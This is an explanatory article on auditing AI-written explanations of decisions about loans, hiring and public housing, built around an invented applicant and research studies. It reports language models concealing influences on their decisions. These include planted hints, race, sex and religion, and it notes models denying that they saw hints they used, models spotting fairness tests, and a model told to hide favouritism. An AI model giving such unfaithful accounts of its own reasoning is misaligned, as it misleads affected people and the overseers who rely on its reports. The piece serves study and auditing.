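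It is hard to change one fact in a file without creating contradictions when other facts depend on it. If Petrie had been in her job for three years, her file would probably contain a longer pay history too. *LIBERTy* (2026) builds its test cases, including CVs, from explicit causal models, so that changing one fact also changes the facts that depend on it. A lender has no such model of its real applicants and would have to check the edited files for contradictions.

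For numerical data, SHAP values are another way to estimate how much each input affected the result. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) computed them for language models that estimate a probability from financial data, to compare the values with the models' own explanations. A lender could use such values as the attribution table that is otherwise missing when a language model decides.

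### Asking the model what would have reversed its decision

A lender might try to avoid this work by asking the model which change would have led to approval. The lender can check the answer by making that change and running the model again.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* tested seven models this way on three small datasets. The researchers ran each model on every possible combination of facts, so they knew exactly which changes would reverse a prediction. When they asked for any change that would reverse a prediction about someone's income, the proposed change worked 97% of the time on average. When they asked for the smallest such change, it worked only 36% of the time. Across all three datasets, the models found the smallest change that worked in 15% of cases when asked for it, and in 3% when asked for any change.

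Without the instruction, models often changed too much. When asked what would put a house above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 described the largest house in the data, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. With the instruction, models usually changed too little. Petrie might read that payments of $1,000 a month would have been low enough, pay off debt to lower them by $50 a month, and be refused again.

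Unstable predictions do not explain the failures. For one model, the researchers reworded the income question 50 times, and 91% of the failed changes failed under every wording.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) asked ten open models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that their own classification of the text would change. The share of edits that worked was 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in model size. The earlier *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A model can change its classification of a review by replacing "terrible" with "great", without having to find a numerical threshold.

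Kalyvas and colleagues also found that a prompt can make an explanation look better while making it less accurate. When they told models to identify the key evidence before editing it, the edits matched human judgments of the evidence more closely but reversed the decision less often.

Loan limits are thresholds, so the lender should search for them itself. With Petrie's time in the job already changed to three years, the lender could try payments of $525 a month, then halve the remaining range after each result. Seven steps would locate the point where refusals turn into approvals to within about $8, provided there is only one such point. At 30 runs a step, the search takes 210 runs.

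### Editing the reasoning and looking inside the model

Some systems write an intermediate result before they decide. Petrie's lender might have its model fill in a checklist, with entries such as "debts within limit: no", and then give a decision. The lender can check whether the decision follows from the checklist. But *Breaking the Chain* (2026) points out that a model could reach the same decision directly from the original file, without relying on its intermediate result. The stronger test is to change the entry to "yes" and see whether the decision changes. This test requires a system that lets the lender alter the model's text partway through.

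Access to the model's internal activity allows a more detailed test. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compared the internal features active when models reasoned in writing with those active when they answered directly, and tested whether the shared features supported the answer. A large overlap did not show whether the shared features had a strong effect on the answer, and some features that affected the answer did not appear in the written reasoning.

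These methods are still far from ready for routine use in checking letters. Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong observer model three tools for reading internal activity, and none improved its predictions of how changing the prompt would affect an answer. The tools often identified the relevant feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but rarely the connection between them.

### Why the tests disagree

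The tests examine different properties, so one explanation can pass some of them and fail others. In Petrie's invented results, changing only her debts or only her time in the job has almost no effect on the decision. Matton's method changes one concept at a time, so it would give a low score to an explanation that cited both. Mayne and colleagues criticise single changes for missing such combinations. Their test cases can differ in two facts at once, and an observer who had read that either ground was enough for a refusal could predict an approval when both were removed.

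Correlation also doesn't measure the size of effects. If every effect in the cheerleader's case were a tenth as large, the correlation would be the same. A model whose answers barely depend on any of the facts can therefore score well if its explanations cite them in the right proportions. Such explanations might hardly help an observer predict decisions.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two faults. An unsound explanation cites a factor that had no influence on the decision, and an incomplete one omits a factor that did. Deleting cited facts can reveal unsoundness but not incompleteness. Both faults affect the correlation, so its value alone does not show which one is present.

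In one of their experiments, the same instruction made a model's explanations more faithful by one measure and much less faithful by another. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions along with a hint that the user preferred one of the answers, then told the models to ignore the user's opinion. For Qwen3.5-9B, the instruction raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.48. It also cut the score for admitting the hint's influence, when the hint had changed the answer, from 0.23 to 0.02.

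Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, applied two other faithfulness measures to the same explanations and got conflicting labels for about half of them. Part of this conflict may arise because, for one measure, they counted only the top-scoring quarter of explanations in each dataset as faithful. If they had counted three-quarters as faithful under the other measure, at least half of the explanations would have received conflicting labels even if both measures had ranked them identically. Still, their advice not to treat any single measure as the truth is sound, and a deployer that reports a faithfulness score should also report which test produced it.

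### From an average to one person's letter

Before a lender sends any letters, average scores can help it choose between models or identify types of case where it should not rely on self-explanations. For instance, a model that scores well on income data but badly on moral dilemmas might be a poor choice for explaining why an agency found someone undeserving of help.

They are much less informative about an individual letter. Suppose the lender's model has an NSG of 0.30 and produces highly misleading explanations 7% of the time. Petrie's letter might be among the 7%, and she couldn't tell from either figure. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not be enough where safety requires a guarantee for the worst case.

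Matton's method produces a score for a single question, but with wide uncertainty. The score of −0.27 in the cheerleader's case has a 90% interval from −0.75 to 0.22, and for another question GPT-4o's interval ran from −0.92 to 0.28. A lender could not responsibly tell an applicant that the explanation she received was faithful based on such an estimate.

The lender can do better by testing the applicant's own file. Karvonen and colleagues report that a complete investigation, with 5 to 15 edits each run repeatedly, costs about $1 to $2 when a leading model conducts it and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper model. Costs will vary with the length of the file and the model that makes the decision, but at similar prices a lender could test every refusal before sending the letter. It should use the exact model version and instructions that produced the decision, since a later version may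 respond differently.

The letter can then report the results directly. In Petrie's case, it might read: "When we reran your application with three years in your job and debt payments of $800 a month, our system approved it in 27 of 30 runs. When we changed only one of these facts, it almost always refused." The lender can support both sentences from its record without knowing how the model reached its answer. But they cover only the facts the lender thought to change, and the test would not have detected anything else in the file that affected the decision.

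## Finding influences that the explanation leaves out

Joan Petrie's lender tested the reasons in her letter by rerunning her application with lower debts and a longer time in her job. Every version kept her name, her neighbourhood and her sentence explaining why she needs a car, so the lender could not tell from those runs whether the model would have approved the same finances under a different name. An unstated influence is a factor that systematically changes decisions but is not given as a reason in the explanations. The lender can find one only by changing something the letter does not mention, so it first has to guess what to change.

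An explanation can give a genuine reason and still leave out such an influence. Luo and colleagues reproduce an example of Matton's in which GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. It preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the sexes were swapped and nothing else changed, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations usually cited skills and often age, but never gender. One cited the younger candidate's problem-solving, and another, after the swap, cited the older candidate's experience. Changing those facts might well have changed the answer too, so an employer who tested only the cited reasons could have accepted both explanations.

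### Planted hints

In early experiments, researchers planted the influence themselves so that they didn't have to guess what it was. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added cues to their prompts, such as a suggested answer attributed to an expert. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), the cues shifted the models' answers without appearing in their chains of thought. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before they answer, by adding six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so the length of an explanation doesn't show that it is complete.

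Young ran a similar test on 12 open reasoning models and found that they acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8% this time, probably in part because the hints were more explicit. For anyone who receives a letter, a rough keyword count is more important. It found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%.

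An affected person normally sees only the final text, so a deployer that keeps the chain of thought should search it for factors the final text omits. Finding none would not show that the explanation is complete. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that 11.8% of about 10,500 hint-driven answers came with no acknowledgment of the hint in either the chain of thought or the final text. Asking the model directly is also unreliable. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that denied seeing any hint while they were using one.

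Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling all such explanations unfaithful. Any explanation in words compresses a complicated computation, so a missing hint may mean only that the explanation is incomplete. When they sampled repeatedly, the small model Gemma-3-4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning a professor's suggestion in at least one of 16 attempts. More attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was in metadata or a visual mark. The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful is fair for people who study models, but it doesn't help Petrie much, who gets only one letter.

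### Race and sex in hiring

A loan file or a résumé rarely contains a hint about the right answer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, looked for influences other than planted hints. They gave models real résumés, varied the names to signal race and sex, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included an instruction against bias.

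With a simple prompt, the instruction kept the differences close to zero. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. With names removed, models still favoured candidates who belonged to an alumni group of a historically Black college over those with a link to Georgetown or Emory, although a college can signal other things besides race.

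None of the explanations the researchers searched mentioned race or sex. They closely examined the 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and the model's reasoning acknowledged neither in any of them.

Karvonen and Marks knew which factors they were looking for. Their method would not have turned up a preference for, say, formal writing.

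### Searching without a list of suspects

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the work of guessing which factors might influence a model's decisions. Software sorts a set of files, such as 2,500 loan applications, into ten groups of similar files and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 files and lists factors that might sway a biased decision-maker. It isn't given the tested model's answers, so it cannot tailor its list to them. For the loan files it proposed 256 factors, of which 152 remained after the removal of duplicates and a check on the edits.

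To make those edits, a second model writes two versions of a file for each factor, one with the factor and one without it or with its opposite. A third model rates up to 100 of these pairs from 1 to 5 on whether everything else stayed the same, and the factor stays in only if at least 75% of its pairs score 4 or 5. Across the three tasks in the paper, this check removed 42% of the factors. Résumé length failed because the shortened résumés had also lost achievements. School prestige failed because the edits often replaced a bachelor's degree with a two-year one.

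The tested model then decides the original files and explains each decision. If it cites a factor as a reason in more than 30% of these explanations, the procedure drops that factor, because the model already states it. In the paired test of each remaining factor, the model decides the two versions of each file separately, and the procedure picks out the pairs in which the decision flips. It drops any factor that the model cites in its explanations for more than 30% of those pairs. Repeating a fact from the file does not count as citing it, but calling it "not a factor" does.

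The procedure checks only the flipped pairs at this stage because two identical decisions give no evidence that the factor mattered. With the limit at 30%, a factor could appear in a quarter of the relevant explanations and still count as unstated. Moving the limit a little would change few results, because models cite most factors either very often or hardly at all. Only about 8% of the factors had rates between 20% and 40% on flipped pairs.

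To save money, the test begins with about 200 files and doubles the number at each stage. It stops early for a factor if the evidence is overwhelming or if the factor has less than a 1% chance of reaching significance.

### One sentence about religion

In one pair from the loan task, two applications from a "Miguel Garcia" differed only in a single sentence about his religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and described his debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern. It approved the other and wrote that his creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation cited religion.

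A lender that checked the refusal by lowering Garcia's debts would probably have seen the loan approved and concluded that the stated reason was genuine. In a sense it was, but his religion seems to have affected how heavily the model weighed the debts, and a test that changes only the debts cannot detect that.

One pair could be a fluke, because the model's answers vary between runs. Over 2,500 files, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. These invented counts match that effect:

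| | Approved as minority religion | Refused as minority religion |
|---|---|---|
| Approved as majority religion | 1,118 | 132 |
| Refused as majority religion | 224 | 1,026 |

The approval rate is 1,250 out of 2,500, or 50.0%, for the majority religion and 1,342 out of 2,500, or 53.7%, for the minority religion. The 2,144 files with the same decision twice add nothing to the comparison. If religion had no effect, the other 356 should split about evenly, 178 each way, like tosses of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from that:

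(224 − 132)² / (224 + 132) = 8,464 / 356 ≈ 23.8

Chance alone would produce a value this high about once in a million tests. At the reported citation rate, the explanations would not mention religion as a reason in about 312 of the 356 flipped cases.

The procedure also has to correct for the number of factors it tests. Testing 152 factors that had no effect, each at the usual 5% level, would still produce seven or eight false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/152, or about 0.00033. With 356 flips, the split must be at least 212 to 144 to pass, a difference of 2.7 points. The split of 224 to 132 passes easily.

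### Whom the models favoured

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models, all now at least a year old: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. The three tasks used real résumés, synthetic loan applications and synthetic university applications. Across these tasks, the procedure reported 52 unstated influences, with effects between 1.5 and 6.0 points.

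| Task | Files | Applicants favoured, with the number of models | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | women (5), Black candidates (5), Spanish speakers (1) | 5.1 points |
| Loans | 2,500 | women (5), fluent writers of English (3), formal writers (2), ethnic or religious minorities (2) | 6.0 points |
| University admissions | 1,500 | racial or ethnic minorities (4), women (3) | 6.0 points |

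Excluding Grok, all 22 findings on gender favoured women, and all 21 on race, ethnicity or religion favoured the minority group. These 43 findings overlap, because the procedure often tested the same influence in several ways, for example by changing first names in one test and pronouns in another. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination against these groups, but they have no direct evidence for this.

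A model can also avoid findings by being open about what influences it. Grok had only three findings, partly because it comments freely on applicants' backgrounds. It mentioned race in 67.5% of its explanations of unedited university applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In a hiring test, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, far more than anything in the table, but the model cited it in 79% of its explanations, so applicants could at least see that influence and argue about it.

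### Audits that point the other way

A lender's model may disfavour minorities. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave each of four small open models two versions of 8,373 mortgage applications that American lenders had denied. One version described the applicant's own neighbourhood, which had a large minority population. The other described a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. Three of the four models denied the first version significantly more often. The gap was widest for mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications with the applicant's own neighbourhood and 34.0% with the mostly white one.

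The fourth model, Mistral-7B, made almost the same decisions for both versions but gave different reasons. Among applications from the same New York neighbourhoods that it denied in both versions, it cited "Other" in 51.3% of cases with the Hispanic neighbourhood and 7.7% with the white one. Comparing only the decisions would have missed that it gave one group a reason too vague to dispute far more often. Telling the models to comply with fair lending law made the gap in "Other" more common across all four.

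These results probably overstate what a real lender would see. The prompts explicitly stated the minority share of the population and left out credit scores and savings, so the models had little else to base a decision on. The prompts also used a format that most of the models had not been trained on.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found almost no effect from changing applicants' names. The study sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and varied only the names. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap was 0.2 points, and its interval excluded the effects of 3 to 5 points that Arcuschin and colleagues found. The newer models may be less biased, but the prompts were minimal and each task used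 only 12 basic profiles. Karvonen and Marks had also found very little bias until they added realistic detail.

Vohra and Ravikiran found that when the models ranked candidates, being listed earlier gave an advantage about as large as any demographic difference they measured. A rejected candidate would not learn of that influence from a letter about her qualifications. The models also identified side-by-side comparisons of identical applications as fairness tests and declared them ties, which is a good reason to submit each version in a separate session.

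*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language in a job advert led models to favour non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit led models to penalise them. Because wording can reverse the result, a lender learns little about its own system from a published audit of the same model. It has to test the model with its own prompt and files.

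### Small effects and imperfect edits

A third of the 52 effects in *Biases in the Blind Spot* have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, which seems to contradict their statistical significance. The main cause is probably the interval formula, which treats the two sets of decisions as if they came from different applicants. For religion, Arcuschin and colleagues give an interval of 0.4 to 7.0 points. If we use the pairing in the invented counts above, the interval is 2.2 to 5.2 points.

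Missed influences are a bigger concern. A lender whose search finds no influences cannot rule them out, because the test reliably detects only effects of about 4 or 5 points or more with typical numbers of files and the strict correction. When the researchers repeated the loan search five times on one model, they found an effect of gender every time but of minority ethnicity only twice. The search also cannot find a factor that the first model never proposes.

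The edits are the weakest part of the method. Some of the changes meant to signal race added membership of a historically Black fraternity, which also adds a line to the résumé. Some of the Spanish edits added experience in bilingual education. The files can also be odd. In one pair, a janitor with an income of $156,564 applied for a $115,486 loan to buy a motorcycle. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged possible fraud when he was "Caucasian" and described his income as strong when he was "African American". The contrast is disturbing, but real lenders receive few such applications, and a model may behave differently on ordinary ones.

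Language models also do most of the judging. The model that decided whether an explanation cited a factor agreed with two human raters, who both co-wrote the paper, on 84% of 100 samples. Its errors were mostly to count a factor as cited when the raters did not, so the procedure is more likely to miss a hidden influence than to report a false one. In another check, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants and to conceal it. The procedure caught 34 of 40 such instructions and always identified which group was favoured. The six misses had the same cause. But the researchers had told the model always to approve one group and reject the other, so the test shows little about whether the procedure can detect an effect of 3 points.

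Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, fair or unfair, and leave it to others to decide whether a factor is legitimate. An employer with many Spanish-speaking customers might defend a preference for Spanish, though it should then state the preference in the job advert. A lender could not defend the religion result, because American credit law prohibits discrimination by religion whichever group benefits.

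### Removing what the explanation does not cite

Luo and colleagues propose a way to avoid the search. The model decides and explains, a second model deletes every fact that the explanation does not cite, and the first model decides again from what is left. The person receives the second decision and its explanation. In their experiments with planted hints, this raised the score on Matton's correlation measure from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B.

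The method changes the decision to fit the explanation, which is reasonable when the deleted fact is someone's sex or religion. It works less well when the influence has already shaped the explanation. In the nursing example, the model credited problem-solving when the younger candidate was a woman and experience when the older candidate was a woman. Deleting the uncited facts would remove gender from the file but might keep the facts that favoured the woman. If a careless first explanation leaves out something that should count for the applicant, such as a guarantor, the method could delete that too, so a lender would need to protect the facts its policy requires.

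### From a pattern to one refusal

Suppose Claude Sonnet 4 refuses a loan to an applicant from the majority religion, who then learns of the result for that model. In the invented counts, the model refused 1,250 applications with the majority religion. Flips in favour of the minority religion outnumber flips the other way by 92, or about 7% of those refusals. The remaining flips roughly cancel out and may just be variation between runs. So religion probably led the model to refuse some applicants, but the finding doesn't identify which ones, and for any particular applicant it probably made no difference.

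That is still more than he learned from the letter. It contradicts any claim that the system considers only finances, and a regulator could act on it without identifying any victims. It also gives him a reason to demand a test of his own file, in which the lender would change only the sentence about religion and run both versions many times.

The number of runs needed depends on how strongly the factor affects him. If the model refuses his file about half the time, the lender would need about 100 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a shift of 20 percentage points, and about 2,500 of each to detect a shift of 4. An average shift of 3.7 points can include much larger shifts for applicants near the borderline, so 100 runs would be worth doing. He could ask for this test through the limited "what if" queries that Huang and Grote propose, if the lender answered each query with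 enough runs.

He could not run the wider search himself, because he has only one file and no access to the system. The lender could, because it has thousands of past applications, the prompt and the exact version of the model. The company that built the model usually lacks the lender's prompt and files. Researchers can test open models on public records, as Agarwal and colleagues did, but they cannot reproduce a private system whose prompt wording might change the result. A regulator with the power to inspect the lender's system could order the search or carry it out.

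Cost is not much of an obstacle to such a search. Arcuschin and colleagues spent about $5,000 on model fees for their study. They estimate that testing one model with 100 factors and 1,000 files would cost roughly $90 to $550, depending mainly on the model's price. Petrie can reasonably ask whether her lender has run such a search on the system that refused her application, and which factors it covered. If the lender has not run one, it has no basis for telling her that nothing else in her file affected the decision.

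## Testing whether acting on the explanation would change the outcome

Gemma-4-12B's explanation for the family refused public housing was accurate, but it gave only the family's assets as the reason and left out the home, which was also enough for a refusal. A family that acted on it could spend months reducing its assets and still be refused.

eCFR's *§ 5.618 Restriction on assistance to families based on assets*, the current text of the rule, bars an agency from renting to a family that either has net assets above $100,000 (a figure that rises with inflation) or owns a suitable home that it has the right to live in and sell. The bar on homeowners does not apply if, for example, the family is offering the home for sale, and a home that is unsafe or too small for the family does not count as suitable. An explanation that mentions only assets gives the family no reason to look for these exceptions.

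### Recourse validity

Arunkumar V calls the missing property "recourse validity". An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites would turn the refusal into an approval while the request and all other facts stay the same.

To put this formally, let *D* be the rule system, which returns ALLOW or DENY for any complete set of facts, and let *x* be the facts of the refused case. *C* is the set of facts that the explanation cites as reasons. *G* is the set of goal facts, which describe what the person is asking for. The facts she may change are the cited ones outside *G*:

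Δ = C \ G

RV = 1 if some case *y* matches *x* on every fact outside Δ and has D(y) = ALLOW. Otherwise, RV = 0.

The goal facts stay fixed because a student who is refused one kind of grant and told to apply for another still hasn't received what she asked for. RV is undefined if the explanation cites no facts, or if the request alone guarantees a refusal.

In this framework, a reason is a set of facts that guarantees refusal whatever the other facts are, but would no longer do so if any fact were dropped from it. (The goal facts are fixed, so a reason lists only the others.) The housing family's refusal has two single-fact reasons, the family's assets and its home. Arunkumar V uses a known result from the logic of explanations, which implies in this setting that an explanation gives recourse if and only if Δ contains at least one fact from every reason.

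Suppose the explanation cites none of the facts that make up one of the reasons for a refusal. Those facts guarantee refusal by themselves, and they stay the same when the person changes the cited facts, so no such change can reverse the decision.

If no change to the cited facts would reverse the refusal, the remaining facts must guarantee it on their own. Removing the facts that this guarantee does not need, one at a time, leaves a reason that includes none of the cited facts. So if an explanation cites at least one fact from every reason, some change to the cited facts would reverse the refusal.

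| Facts cited to the housing family | Reason left untouched | Recourse |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Home | No |
| Home | Assets | No |
| Assets and income | Home | No |
| Assets and home | None | Yes |

One reason can be enough if all the reasons have a fact in common. Suppose Joan Petrie's lender waived both its debt rule and its employment rule for anyone with a guarantor. It would then have two reasons for refusing her: she has high debts and no guarantor, and she is new in her job and has no guarantor. A letter that gave either reason in full would mention that she has no guarantor, and finding one would get her the loan. A deployer can therefore tell from its rules, before a model writes any letters, whether letters that give a single reason will fail.

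### The experiment

Arunkumar V turned seven real sets of rules into programs. Three cover food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four control access to documents, code and computer clusters. Each program uses five to ten facts, few enough to run every combination. In six of the seven systems, when a refusal had two or more reasons, fixing only one of them, whichever it was, would not have reversed the decision in 95% to 100% of cases. In the seventh, the reasons share a fact about the person's role, and fixing any one of them was always enough to reverse the decision.

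These are shares of possible combinations, not of real applicants. The public housing program refuses 2,292 of its 2,304 combinations, 2,204 of them for more than one reason. Real applicants probably fail far fewer rules at once.

Arunkumar V drew 30 refusals with several reasons and 30 with one from each system, for a total of 420 cases. Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations under various prompts, answering each prompt five times. The larger models explained only the 210 cases with several reasons. The standard prompt supplied the rules and asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. Another model then listed the facts given as reasons in each explanation, and a program checked whether changing them could reverse the refusal. A person also labelled 200 of the explanations, and the verdicts agreed 95% of the time.

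When a refusal had several reasons, five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave recourse 92% to 99% of the time. Four open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters did so 44% to 97% of the time, and eleven smaller ones 23% to 70%. In the public housing cases, the small models gave a true reason 99% of the time on average but gave recourse only 20% of the time.

The rates fell as the number of independent reasons rose:

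| Independent reasons | Small open models | Open models with reasoning on | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 76% | 84% |

The last row covers only 34 cases, in which a person would have to change 4.5 facts on average. The commercial models ran at low reasoning effort. When Arunkumar V reran three of them on these cases at high effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76% to 93% and GPT-6 Luna from 76% to 88%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 76% to 78%.

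Turning on reasoning raised four open models' scores from 40–77% to 89–99%. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* found no such benefit when models described changes that would reverse their own predictions, probably because a reasoning model can check a written policy rule by rule but has no list of its own decision boundaries to consult.

Different models also tend to pick the same reason. In a separate test on an invented rule system, Arunkumar V compared the reasons that three small models gave most often in each case. Any two models agreed in 73% to 82% of cases, compared with about 40% expected by chance. A deployer that asks a second small model to explain the decision may therefore get the same incomplete answer and take it as confirmation.

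### Why checks of correctness miss the failure

A good check should give higher scores to explanations that offer recourse. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that the check scores a randomly chosen explanation with recourse above a randomly chosen one without it. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect check gets 1.

When a refusal had one reason, checking whether a small model's explanation gave a true reason predicted very well whether acting on the explanation would reverse the refusal (AUROC 0.93). When a refusal had several reasons, the same check scored 0.49 across all 20 models. A stricter check, whether the explanation covered at least one reason completely, scored 0.48, and acting on 37% of the explanations that passed it would still have left the person refused. Counting the cited facts did better, at 0.75, but an explanation could pass that check by listing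 everything in the file.

Arunkumar V also asked three language models to each judge 2,800 explanations. Each model received the rules and the case, and answered two questions on a scale from 1 to 5: whether the reasons were true, and whether the request would be allowed if the person changed exactly the facts the explanation gave as reasons. The table shows how well each answer predicted recourse.

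| Judge | "Are the reasons true?" | "Would changing these facts work?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 |

On the first question, the judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5. These high scores were mostly justified, because the reasons were usually true. Two of the judges answered the second question well, but Arunkumar V could tell that the third was unreliable only by comparing its answers with the exact calculation. A deployer whose rules already run as a program should use the program. If the rules exist only as text, the deployer could use a strong judge after testing it on cases where someone has worked out the answer.

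*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on applying written rules to cases about policies, contracts, regulations and basketball trades, and found a similar weakness. Even when the models reached the right decision, the reasons they gave were incomplete or inconsistent 40% of the time on average. In one example, a model correctly rejected a claim but gave a missed deadline as the reason, although the claimant had a valid waiver. The correct reason was that the claim was not covered.

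Zhao and colleagues tested eighteen existing evaluators on these correct decisions, and the best scored an AUROC of 0.57 at telling complete grounds from incomplete ones. The language models among them had been given explicit criteria for completeness, so telling a judge to look for gaps may not be enough. Asking about the outcome may work better because a judge can find the answer by applying the rules again. But the two studies used different tasks and judges, and completeness is also a stricter standard than giving recourse. In Arunkumar V's study, 23% of the explanations that gave recourse were incomplete.

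### Comparing the remedies

Arunkumar V tried the widest range of prompts on three small models. The table shows the share of explanations that offered recourse in cases with several reasons. The model had the rules in every row.

| What the prompt asked for or added | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short note for the audit log | 40% | 23% | 31% |
| Tell the person exactly what would need to change | 34% | 25% | 29% |
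| Explain to the person, at any length | 59% | 37% | 53% |
| Short note naming every rule that caused the refusal | 79% | 84% | 55% |
| Smallest sufficient change, already worked out | 90% | 79% | 58% |
| Every reason, already worked out | 98% | 99.7% | 87% |

Asking what the person should change made almost no difference. Addressing the person helped mainly because it removed the length limit. When Arunkumar V kept the limit of two to four sentences, the results stayed within 4 points of those for the audit note.

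Adding one sentence to the prompt that asks for every rule raised the scores of all 14 open models that had scored below 90%, by 14 to 61 points. But the small models wrote longer explanations, and nearly all of them cited more facts irrelevant to the refusal. Combining this instruction with reasoning worked better than either alone. The two models tested this way gave recourse in 97% to 98% of cases, and in 84% to 90% of cases with four or more reasons.

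The best open model, Gemma-4-31B, dropped the most when the rules were left out, from 97% to 58% overall and from 100% to 15% on public housing. Some small models scored higher without the rules, although they gave true grounds less often. They may have guessed at more facts and mentioned the right ones by luck, which is a reason to measure irrelevant facts alongside recourse.

The best remedy is to compute the reasons from the rules and put them in the prompt. Petrie's first lender can take the reasons directly from its log. With more complicated rules, the deployer needs a program that also finds combinations of facts that together lead to refusal. Someone still has to check the letter, since Llama-3.1-8B failed 13% of the time even with every reason in the prompt.

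### Whether the advice works as written

An explanation has recourse validity if some change to the facts it cites would alter the outcome, even if the explanation never suggests that change. Arunkumar V therefore had a model list the specific changes each explanation proposed, and reran the rules with exactly those changes.

The results were much worse. When the three small models had to say exactly what would need to change, 81% to 86% of their explanations proposed something specific, but following the advice led to approval only 17% to 21% of the time. The advice worked in about 60% of cases when the explanation had recourse validity, and almost never otherwise. Arunkumar V then tested explanations written to the person, with no length limit, by thirteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The advice worked as written in 8% to 56% of them, depending on the model.

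Nobody checked the lists of proposed changes by hand, so these figures are less certain than the others. Some of the failures probably came from explanations that described a problem without giving a value to aim for. "Your debts are too high" cites the right fact, but Petrie needs to know that her monthly payments must fall to $900. Before sending the letter, a deployer can catch both kinds of failure by applying the letter's advice to a copy of the file and running the decision again.

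In another test, six language models played the part of readers, who saw 120 refusals and chose which facts they would change. When the explanation gave one correct reason, they chose enough facts to change the outcome in 1% to 4% of trials. When it gave every reason, they did so in 11% to 96%. Arunkumar V warns that this is not evidence about how people read explanations. The wide range does suggest that weak readers may change too few facts even when the explanation is complete, but only a study with people could settle this.

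The study has other limits. The cases are artificial, and the programs simplify the regulations. The food assistance rules, for example, cover only people who live alone. Most of the open models ran without reasoning, though they might use it in practice. The comparison between prompts that give one reason and prompts that give all of them is more reliable than any single percentage, because it follows from the proof.

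### When one action changes several facts

Recourse validity assumes that a person can change the cited facts without changing anything else. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) question this assumption, and several others behind explanations that pick out a few facts, in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*.

One action can change several facts in a person's file. Suppose Petrie had been in her job for thirteen months, so that her debts were the only ground for refusing her. Her lender could truthfully tell her in its letter that take-home pay of $3,375 would have got her the loan. If she then moved to a better-paid job, she would pass the debt rule but fail the employment rule, which the letter had not mentioned because she met it at the time. The explanation has recourse validity, but the most natural way of following it would lead to another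 refusal. The lender should therefore also tell her what must stay the same.

For the housing family, selling the home would remove one ground for refusal, but the proceeds could keep the family above the asset limit. An adviser would want to check both rules together before the family sold the home.

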